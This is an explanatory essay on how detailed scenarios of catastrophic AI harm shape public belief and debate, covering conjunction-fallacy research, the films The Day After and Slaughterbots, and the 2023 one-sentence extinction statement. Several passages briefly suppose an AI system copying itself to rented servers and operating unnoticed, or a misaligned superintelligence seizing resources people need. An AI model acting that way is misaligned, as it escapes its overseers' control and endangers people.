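# How concrete scenarios of catastrophic AI harm affect public debate on existential risk

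## What a concrete scenario is and how detail affects belief

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers, heads of AI companies and campaigners have warned of it in open letters, books, films and papers for governments. Others in the field think the risk is remote, or that talk of it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Much of the argument between them is about the steps by which a computer system would kill or disempower everyone.

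Some people who warn of AI catastrophe describe the steps that could lead to it, at times with dates and invented companies. Others decline to, arguing that nobody can predict the moves of a system more capable than its makers, much as a chess novice can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing how. Sceptics often call such descriptions science fiction, and they hold that a danger nobody can describe is not credible and gives a government nothing to act on.

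These two complaints are compatible, although people who issue warnings sometimes treat them as a trap. A person can reasonably ask for a mechanism and then find the one offered far-fetched. The difficulty is that the public first met scenarios of AI catastrophe in films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper of advice for campaigners, argue that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* gave the public a way to picture a loss of control over AI, but also made the subject look like a matter for heroes and killer robots. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The academics thought that the common stories about AI sat at two extremes, threat and cure-all, and that both misled the public. Chubb and colleagues recorded the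 opinions of people who study AI stories, but did not measure how audiences respond to the stories.

### Terms

Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Existential risk is narrower, because catastrophic harm need not end humanity. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic, but humanity would very probably recover. The difference matters because many stories told to support a warning of extinction describe only a catastrophe and leave the reader to work out how it would lead to extinction.

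A concrete scenario describes a harmful event, including the actors, steps and consequences, and often dates. One might begin, "A company trains a system in March, the system copies itself to rented servers in April, and by June it is running the company's accounts." A general warning is a claim that AI could cause catastrophe, without the steps that would lead to it. Many texts fall in between, such as those that name a type of danger, like engineered disease, but don't specify who would do what.

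Several other terms recur:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Immediate harms | Harms AI already causes or is causing now, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children |
| Superintelligence | An AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work |
| Misalignment | An AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend |
| AI agent | An AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps |
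| Salience | How high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them |
| Distraction hypothesis | The claim that talk of AI extinction lowers concern about immediate harms |

Salience, or how much priority people give an issue, is easy to confuse with belief. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say that loss of control over AI concerns them. Yet when the Seismic Foundation, the campaigning group where two of them work, surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A scenario could change how many people say they are concerned about AI without changing how highly they rank it, or the reverse.

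### Forecasts, illustrations and planning exercises

Authors write scenarios for different purposes, and which objections are fair depends on the purpose. An author who offers a forecast claims that the events are likely, or at least more likely than the alternatives, and readers can later check the claim against what happened. An author who offers an illustration claims only that there is at least one way to get from the present to the harm. To refute it, a critic has to show that some step could not happen, not just that the whole story is improbable. A planning exercise involves almost no claim about probability. Officials who rehearse for a flood pick one that will test the pumps and the phone lines, and the rehearsal succeeds if it exposes a weakness, whether or not that flood ever comes.

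Many documents mix these purposes. Readers can take a story with dates, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as a forecast of every month it covers, even when its authors are much less sure of some months than others.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability. But they thought scenarios "can be highly misleading" as a main tool for estimating probabilities. A scenario sets a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. Extinction by AI, for example, includes every particular story in which AI causes extinction, so it cannot be less probable than any of them. A reader who gives one such story a 2% chance must therefore give extinction by AI at least a 2% chance.

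### The arithmetic of detail

For any two events A and B, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A), because A happens whenever both happen and may also happen without B. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule. It holds whether or not A and B are related. It also holds for events that can happen only once, so it applies to an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

A scenario is a long conjunction. Take a story with ten steps, each of them 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is the product:

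0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that it all happens as told is about 11%, even though each step looks like a safe bet. This result is very sensitive to the figure for each step. At 90% a step the story comes to 35%, at 95% to 60%, and at 70% to less than 3%. Two people who differ modestly at every step can therefore differ enormously about how likely the whole story is, without disagreeing sharply about any one step.

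The calculation is easy to misuse because it needs the chance of each step *given the earlier ones*. Multiplying the stand-alone chances of steps that tend to occur together will usually give a figure that is too low. For example, a company that has lost control of one copy of a system is much more likely to lose control of a second. The calculation also treats every detail as necessary, when many could change without affecting the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction by AI, makes this point in the essay *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts an imaginary futurist's story of an arms race to ask how the futurist knows that the country will be China. The story may end the same way with a different country. Leaving the country unnamed makes the story more probable, though most readers will find it less gripping.

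The sceptic's multiplication of ten steps at 80% each gives the probability of one story, but extinction could happen in other ways. Tversky and Kahneman state the general rule that an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its disjoint outcomes, meaning outcomes of which only one can occur. If twenty mutually exclusive paths to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the total is 20%. Proving one path impossible lowers the total to 19%, and proving ten impossible lowers it to 10%, provided the proofs do not make the remaining paths likelier. If the paths are instead independent and more than one can occur, the chance of at least one of the twenty is slightly lower than the sum, at about 18%.

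So refuting one path does not refute the risk. But the reply works only if the twenty paths exist and 1% is a sensible figure for each, because twenty paths at 0.01% each come to only 0.2%. Paths also share steps. If all twenty require an AI system to acquire goals its developers did not intend and to act on them unnoticed for months, a good argument against that happening lowers the probability of all twenty. A critic therefore makes a stronger case by challenging the shared steps than by finding flaws in one scenario, and an author makes a scenario more useful by marking which steps are shared and which are illustrative detail.

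### What detail does to people's estimates

The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed event more probable than a less detailed event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman found it in forecasts as well as in puzzles about character. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, though the second event is one way for the first to happen.

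Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them working analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated a 0.47% chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, more than three times as high.

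Detail seems to make a scenario more believable largely by suggesting causal links. In another problem, 58% of 115 students wrongly judged that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the link by giving the heart attack to one man and the age to an unrelated man, the error rate among a new group of 90 fell to 29%. Adding a motive has the same effect. Students read about a Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked how likely a police investigation was to reach various conclusions. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked that above his being a drug addict. When the item added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did.

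Tversky and Kahneman concluded from problems of this type that people tend to judge an event more probable when it is described with an added cause or motive that explains it reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to them unprompted. Skilled writers of AI scenarios look for such causes. In another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned futurists that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible even though it necessarily makes the event less probable.

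The forecasters in Istanbul can be defended, however, because none of them saw both statements. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.47% was the better-informed figure and 0.14% the mistake. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. (This defence does not apply to the heart-attack problem, because everyone who answered it saw both statements.) A reader whose estimate of AI risk rises after a detailed story may likewise have been misled by the story, or may have learned of a possibility they had not considered.

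In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" cover the same deaths, but people generally judge the longer version more probable. Breaking an event into its parts in this way, called unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

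Unpacking differs from the earthquake story because a list of paths to AI catastrophe that ends with "or any other path" still describes the whole event. A higher estimate after reading the list may therefore correct an earlier one that was too low. A single story describes only one way the event could happen, so rating it as more likely than the whole event is always an error. By the same theory, a list of things that might stop a dangerous system in time, such as a failed safety test, an employee who raises the alarm or a shortage of computing power, should lower estimates of the risk. Readers who see only one of the two lists should expect it to shift their estimate in its direction.

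### Imagining an event

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even when people aren't asked to give reasons for it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, although their predictions of its record did not shift. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

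Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If that is right, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) tested this by asking people to imagine catching a disease. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch the disease, while people who had struggled to imagine the obscure ones thought it less likely.

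Imagining something can also affect behaviour. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

The disease experiment points to a problem for AI scenarios that are hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nothing in human experience resembles death by swarms of nanomachines, the microscopic robots that appear in some accounts of AI takeover. A reader who tries and fails to picture such a death may end up less convinced than a reader of the general warning. This evidence suggests that a story built from familiar parts, such as a forged email, a power cut or a bribed official, should be more convincing, regardless of how likely either story is.

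Imagining an event does not always make it seem more likely. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, two experiments with mock jurors, people gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. But *A Terrible Future*, a 2019 study of terrorism, found that people who imagined a future attack rated the risk no higher than people who had not. One possible explanation in the study is that news coverage has already made attacks so vivid that imagining one adds little. The same may be true of killer robots after forty years of films. If so, a scenario that is unfamiliar but easy to picture would have more room to affect how likely people think a catastrophe is.

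Much of this evidence comes from students and mock jurors judging floods, elections and illnesses, with which everyone has some experience. It is uncertain how much of the evidence applies to an event with no precedent.

### Vividness and persuasion

Vivid detail can raise people's estimates in a questionnaire, but the evidence that it changes their minds about a policy is much weaker than campaigners tend to assume. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed experiments that gave people the same message in a vivid or a pallid form, for example in concrete or abstract language, or with or without pictures. Most of the experiments found no difference in persuasion. Some psychologists have replied that the vivid versions were not vivid enough. There is better evidence that people remember vivid material.

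Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) reported in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and that when it does, it can make a message more or less persuasive. Their explanation is that vivid material brings more thoughts to mind, and the effect depends on whether those thoughts favour the message. This fits the problem of scenarios that sound like science fiction fairly well, since a vivid scene with a robot army may remind readers of a film.

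Freling (2014) describes a substantial body of research in which a single anecdote outweighs statistics that contradict it, even though the statistics cover far more cases. People who campaign on immediate harms can use this advantage directly because they have named victims and grieving families, while those who warn of extinction have no actual extinction to report. A fictional scenario is written like a case history but describes no real case, and readers who notice this have a fair reason to discount it.

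### What it means to clarify or polarise a debate

A scenario clarifies a disagreement if, after reading it, people can name the step they dispute. Someone who began with "I don't believe AI will end humanity" might then say, "I accept that a system might copy itself to other servers, but I don't believe it could pay for them for six months without anyone noticing." The second objection is specific enough that the two sides could look for evidence on it. More modestly, a scenario can also clarify by helping readers state correctly what the warning claims, whether or not they believe it.

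Polarisation means that opinions move further apart over time, between individuals or between groups such as political parties. Suppose that supporters of one party rate the risk at 4 on a ten-point scale, on average, and supporters of another rate it at 6. If a scenario raises both ratings by one point, people have changed their minds but the gap is the same. If the first group drops to 3 while the second rises to 7, the gap has doubled. Opinions can also spread out within each party while the party averages stay the same. The academics whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed called AI stories polarised, meaning that the stories sat at extremes. The audience's opinions may or may not do the same. An angry exchange between two commentators counts as polarisation only if one of them, or somebody listening, ends up further from the other side than before.

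The two outcomes can occur together. A story may show two people exactly where they differ and leave each more certain of being right.

The classic reason to fear polarisation is an experiment on capital punishment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Forty-eight undergraduates, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, each read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. At the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become less so. If people respond to mixed evidence this way, a detailed AI scenario should be especially likely to divide the public further, because each detail gives believers and sceptics another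 reason to hold the view they started with.

Later and much larger experiments mostly contradict the second half of that finding. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students to report how far their views had shifted, which is less reliable than comparing their views before and after. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Alexander Coppock (2022) brought together survey experiments on many policy questions and found that the same information usually moves opposed groups in the same direction, by small and similar amounts. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) showed more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 issues, many of them politically charged, and found no reliable sign that the corrections strengthened mistaken beliefs.

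The first half of the 1979 finding, that people tend to rate unwelcome evidence as poor evidence, has held up better. They may still move a little towards that evidence, so a reader who calls a scenario science fiction may have been influenced by it anyway. It is reasonable to start by expecting an AI scenario to shift believers and sceptics slightly in the same direction, leaving the gap between them about as wide as before. That expectation comes from experiments in which researchers choose what everyone reads. Outside experiments, the gap can still widen, because people pick their own stories and often hear what their party or favourite commentator thinks of a story before they read it.

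## Two films: nuclear war in 1983 and autonomous drones in 2017

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Estimates of its audience range from 80 million to more than 100 million, in a country of about 234 million people. The film is a useful precedent for AI scenarios because researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast, which provides some evidence of what it changed.

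The film follows people in Lawrence, Kansas, and nearby Kansas City, a region full of missile silos. A farming family prepares for a wedding while news bulletins report a crisis over Berlin. The crisis becomes a war in Europe, the United States launches the missiles from the silos, and Soviet warheads destroy Kansas City. Afterwards a surgeon tries to keep a hospital going, and the government asks farmers to scrape off their contaminated topsoil and replant. By the end, most of the main characters are dead or dying.

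Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, a history of the film and its reception, describes how ABC tried to keep the film out of politics. The film-makers turned down the Department of Defense's help because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. ABC also cut a reference to the planned deployment of new American Pershing missiles in West Germany, which was dividing Europe and America at the time. The film was very specific about the war's consequences but vague about its causes, and viewers never learn which side used nuclear weapons first.

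Even showing the consequences of nuclear war was politically sensitive, because officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had been telling the public that such a war would be survivable. One said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Nicholas Meyer, the director, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

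Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to move the public. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. Conservatives predicted panic. David Gergen, the White House communications director, objected that the film did not address how to prevent a nuclear war, which he thought the more important question. On 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why existing policy had to continue. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight after the film. He called it a vivid portrayal of why nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that preventing such a war had been American policy for decades.

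### What the surveys found

Much of the press coverage was about whether the film would traumatise people, which it mostly did not. Hotlines for distressed viewers stayed largely quiet, and researchers who surveyed parents the following night found that children had not been very upset overall, although older children were more upset than younger ones.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial changes in the salience of nuclear war, in how likely people thought it was, and in how they felt about it. People gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent it, yet were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. This is odd, since people who feel powerless usually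 do less. The survey measured only intentions, and people often do less than they intend.

Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the controversy around the film had its own effect, which is plausible because the film had been on magazine covers and in the news for weeks. But other news could also have caused changes in both groups. The Soviet Union walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast, according to notes published with Reagan's diary entry of 23 November 1983. The intention to take part in anti-nuclear activities was stronger among people who had watched, which is better evidence that the film itself had an effect.

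*The Day After* hardly changed opinions on policy. For *Before and After The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast, and looked at how many people contacted Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups. They found that the film had not changed views of weapons or nuclear war, or started a new protest movement. The one surprise was a small patriotic rally in support for Reagan.

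The two sets of results are compatible. Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly about fears, expectations and intentions, while Crossen and colleagues asked mainly about defence policy. A person can come to believe that they would die in a nuclear war and still think that more missiles are the best way to avoid one. The freeze also had limited room to gain support, because as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured it in 1982 polls.

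Much less is known about how long these effects lasted, which a telephone survey on the same night could not measure. Six months later, according to Overpeck, a group of high school students from New York and Chicago gave mixed accounts. One planned to vote on the nuclear issue that autumn and said the film had something to do with it. Another said that he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then lost interest.

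The film does not seem to have helped people identify what they disagreed about. A television news programme interviewed two families active on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. Both saw the film as an argument against deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. One family called it propaganda and the other hoped it would wake people up, but neither could name a particular part that they accepted or rejected. This is understandable because their dispute was about whether more weapons would make a war less likely, which the film barely covered.

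A survey study of the climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) gives a partial check on these results. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days, far faster than climate scientists thought possible. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before and after its release. Viewers were more worried about global warming than non-viewers, thought various kinds of damage were more likely, and were more willing to act. They were also more likely to think the climate can change abruptly once it passes a threshold. This comparison probably overstates the film's effect, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to see it. Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas, so its influence on national opinion was small.

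### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

The most famous claim about *The Day After* is about its effect on Reagan. JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* quotes Meyer as saying that the film sent Reagan into such a tailspin that he signed the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) calls its influence on Reagan perhaps its greatest achievement, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the film as a turning point for foreign policy. The Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Television* claims more modestly that the film, the freeze movement and a huge disarmament rally in June 1982 together gave Reagan part of his reason to change course.

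Reagan saw the film early, on a tape at Camp David. In his diary entry of 10 October 1983 he called it "very effective" and said that it left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Reagan does not write in the entry that the film made him reconsider his stance on nuclear weapons, although Film-Forward describes it that way.

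The dates also count against the strong version. Nineteen months before the broadcast, Reagan (1982) had told the public that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The central idea of the 1987 treaty was the even older "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. A White House memo, *The Zero Option Proposal to the Soviets* (Skidmore, 1987), traces it to a speech Reagan gave about two years before the film. After the broadcast, he went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. Overpeck notes that Reagan said in his memoirs that he responded to the danger by speeding up research on missile defence, which is not what the freeze movement wanted.

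The film may have helped soften Reagan's tone towards Moscow in January 1984, when he gave a speech calling for dialogue. But he had other reasons to be frightened in the autumn of 1983. In early November the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for a real attack. On 18 November Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. He called the briefing a "most sobering experience", and wrote in his diary that day that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. The film probably added to a fear he already had, but there is no good evidence that it changed what he thought the United States should do about it.

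### Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film released on 12 November 2017, depicted a weapon that did not yet exist, unlike the nuclear weapons in *The Day After*. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, made the film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. That month, campaigners showed it in Geneva, where governments were meeting under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

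The film opens with a product launch, where an executive on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills its target with a shaped charge, a small explosive that concentrates its force in one direction. He says a $25 million order would kill half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says the film shows what would happen if someone combined and miniaturised technologies that already exist.

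Russell wanted to replace the *Terminator* picture of autonomous weapons with something more realistic. The film had more than two million views within weeks, but there is no before-and-after survey comparable to those of 1983. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos found that 61% of adults in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although nothing links that figure to the film.

The most detailed criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017, he disputed four assumptions behind the story: that governments would mass-produce these drones as weapons of mass destruction, that governments would fail to keep them from terrorists, that terrorists could mount large, coordinated attacks,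 and that there would be no effective defence. He did not dispute that somebody could put a small explosive on a small drone.

Scharre wrote mostly about defences. He said that the United States was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film also shows larger drones blowing holes in walls to let the small ones in, and Scharre's answer to that was to use several layers of defence.

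Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Killing a hundred thousand people with rifles takes a great many willing soldiers, but a small group can launch as many autonomous weapons as it can buy, because they don't need operators.

The two sides could agree on how well a defence such as chicken wire works and still disagree about the threat. Suppose that defences stop 95% of drones. If an attacker sends 100, five get through, and Scharre is right that the threat is manageable. But 5,000 get through if the attacker sends 100,000. The dispute therefore depends on how many drones an attacker could obtain, and on whether defences would remain as effective as the number grew.

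Scharre's other main objection was that the treaty the film argued for, a ban on autonomous weapons, would not stop terrorists from building crude versions at home. Russell and his co-authors answered that the historical record contradicts the claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. The usual examples are the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Neither has stopped every violation, but a cult making its own nerve gas cannot produce nearly as much as an arms industry could. The same reasoning applies to drones if the main danger is quantity, but a ban would do little to stop a terrorist who needs only ten.

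Scharre also pointed out that it was unclear whether a ban would cover the weapons in the film, because they are "fairly discriminate". Campaigners for a treaty had often argued that machines could not tell a soldier from a civilian, but the drones in the film are frightening because they can find exactly the people their owners want dead. This is a good reason not to use the film to support that argument, though it doesn't make the drones any less dangerous.

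Russell and his co-authors called it wishful thinking to suppose that an unregulated arms race in these weapons would make people safer. Scharre responded with a third article in February 2018.

*Slaughterbots* did well at letting people name the step they disputed. Engineers could even test one step without first settling whether the whole story was probable. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics, citing the film, set off a three-gram shaped charge against a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. However, the people arguing over these steps were specialists writing at length in an engineering magazine. A CNN journalist thought the wider debate had become sensationalistic, moving from open letters about "armed quadcopters" in 2015 to "slaughterbots" two years later.

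### What has happened since

The talks in Geneva have moved slowly. They work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and several military powers, including Russia and the United States, have opposed a ban. In 2019 the participants agreed on eleven guiding principles that are not legally binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, voted 166 to three for a resolution calling for further consultations. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was still none in the autumn of that year, and the Geneva group's mandate was due to run until a review conference in November. The talks began before the film, and it would be hard to show that the film sped them up.

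Drone warfare has moved much faster, and has given each side some evidence. Russia and Ukraine have used small explosive drones on a scale that few people expected in 2017. By 2025 Ukraine was making millions a year, and officials attributed most casualties at the front to drones. That counts against Scharre's doubts about mass production, although both countries built the drones for the battlefield, not for massacring a city. Soldiers have hung nets over roads to catch them, a defence similar to the chicken wire Scharre suggested. Jamming also worked well until engineers began to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables or add software that steers the last stretch of the flight without a signal.

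In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with more than a hundred drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. The attack showed that a coordinated launch from inside a country can get past its air defences, as in the film. But a state intelligence service had planned it for well over a year, human operators took part, and the targets were aircraft. Most small drones in the war have had human pilots. The event at the centre of *Slaughterbots*, a swarm hunting down large numbers of people by their faces, has not happened.

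### The argument from memory

Trippenbach and colleagues found extinction the weakest theme in their own test of campaign messages. They argue that a film about nuclear war could succeed where warnings about AI have not, because nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, schoolchildren saw the pictures, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Audiences could connect the film to something they or their parents remembered, which they cannot do with an AI takeover.

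This is partly right. In late 1981 three-quarters of Americans in one poll expected a nuclear war within a few years, so the film's audience was already frightened. But few people in Kansas had lived through an air raid. Schofield and Pavelchak found that the film and the controversy around it lowered Americans' estimates of their chance of surviving a nuclear war, which could hardly have happened if the memory of Hiroshima had been enough to tell them what one would be like. Viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became more worried about abrupt climate change, which no living person had experienced either. People seem able to draw on other experiences to imagine such events. In the ABC discussion after *The Day After*, as Film-Forward recounts, the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel told a sceptic that he knew "the impossible is possible", and he was thinking of the Nazi camps, not of Hiroshima.

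Memory of past events also lends less support to a warning of extinction than to a warning of catastrophe. Hiroshima showed what one bomb does to a city, but not that a large nuclear war could end humanity. That claim, which *The Day After* did not try to illustrate, was new and disputed in 1983 and rested on models of how smoke would cool the climate.

More importantly, Hiroshima had shown that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. Reagan, Shultz and the freeze campaigners all accepted that a warhead would destroy Kansas City, and they argued about policy from there. The main dispute about AI takeover is whether the proposed mechanism would work, so *The Day After* is a poor guide to what a film about it could achieve. *Slaughterbots* is a better guide because its critics also doubted that the attacks would work as shown. They could test parts of the scenario with a small explosive and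 a model head, and later against the record of a real war. For AI takeover, the equivalent evidence has to come from experiments on AI systems and accidents involving them.

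## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The statement does not describe a scenario in which AI causes extinction.

More than 350 people signed the statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signers included Bill Gates and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who models nuclear winter. The third Turing Award winner, Yann LeCun, did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta,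 where he ran AI research.

### Why the organisers left out the mechanism

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, according to CNN (2023). Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. The statement's preamble gives a similar reason for keeping it short. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make this easier by showing how many experts shared their concern.

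Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, gave another reason for keeping the statement short in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). A short sentence could unite the signatories even though they disagreed about which dangers were serious and what to do about them. He had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". One reader made the same point in a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, writing that the more a statement says, the more likely it is that someone whose name you want will disagree with it.

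Krueger himself did describe a mechanism to the committee. He said that developers can only approximately give an AI system the goals they intend, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligence to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own goals. He also expected that if companies kept control of such systems, people would still lose their jobs and political power to AI. A signatory could easily have accepted one of these paths and rejected the other.

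The best-known earlier warning was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots*. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all jobs, or develop minds that might replace humanity. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed it, but Roose noted that few of them came from the leading AI companies. Two months later, the heads of three of those companies signed the one-sentence statement, which did not ask them to do anything in particular. Neither text describes the steps by which AI would cause extinction.

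Such a short sentence also let people sign without agreeing on what it meant. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought AI deserved about as much effort as they did. He also quoted three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off. Another reader on LessWrong suggested asking every signatory to rate the probability of each specific risk, which would have shown what they disagreed about.

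### How officials and newspapers used it

Officials had begun to talk about extreme risks before the statement appeared. On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die. The Independent reported that she and several others in the room chuckled. When reporters asked her about the one-sentence statement two months later, she answered seriously that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI to seize its opportunities. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* shows that this was already the official line, quoting President Biden writing almost the same words on 4 May.

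Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement. The government's account of the meeting lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak then shared the statement online and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. Some months later, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the statement most directly, reading it to the European Parliament in her annual address that September and proposing an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

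It is therefore hard to credit the statement with changing any government's policy. It gave politicians a sentence, signed by famous people, that they could quote without defending a particular account of how AI would kill people.

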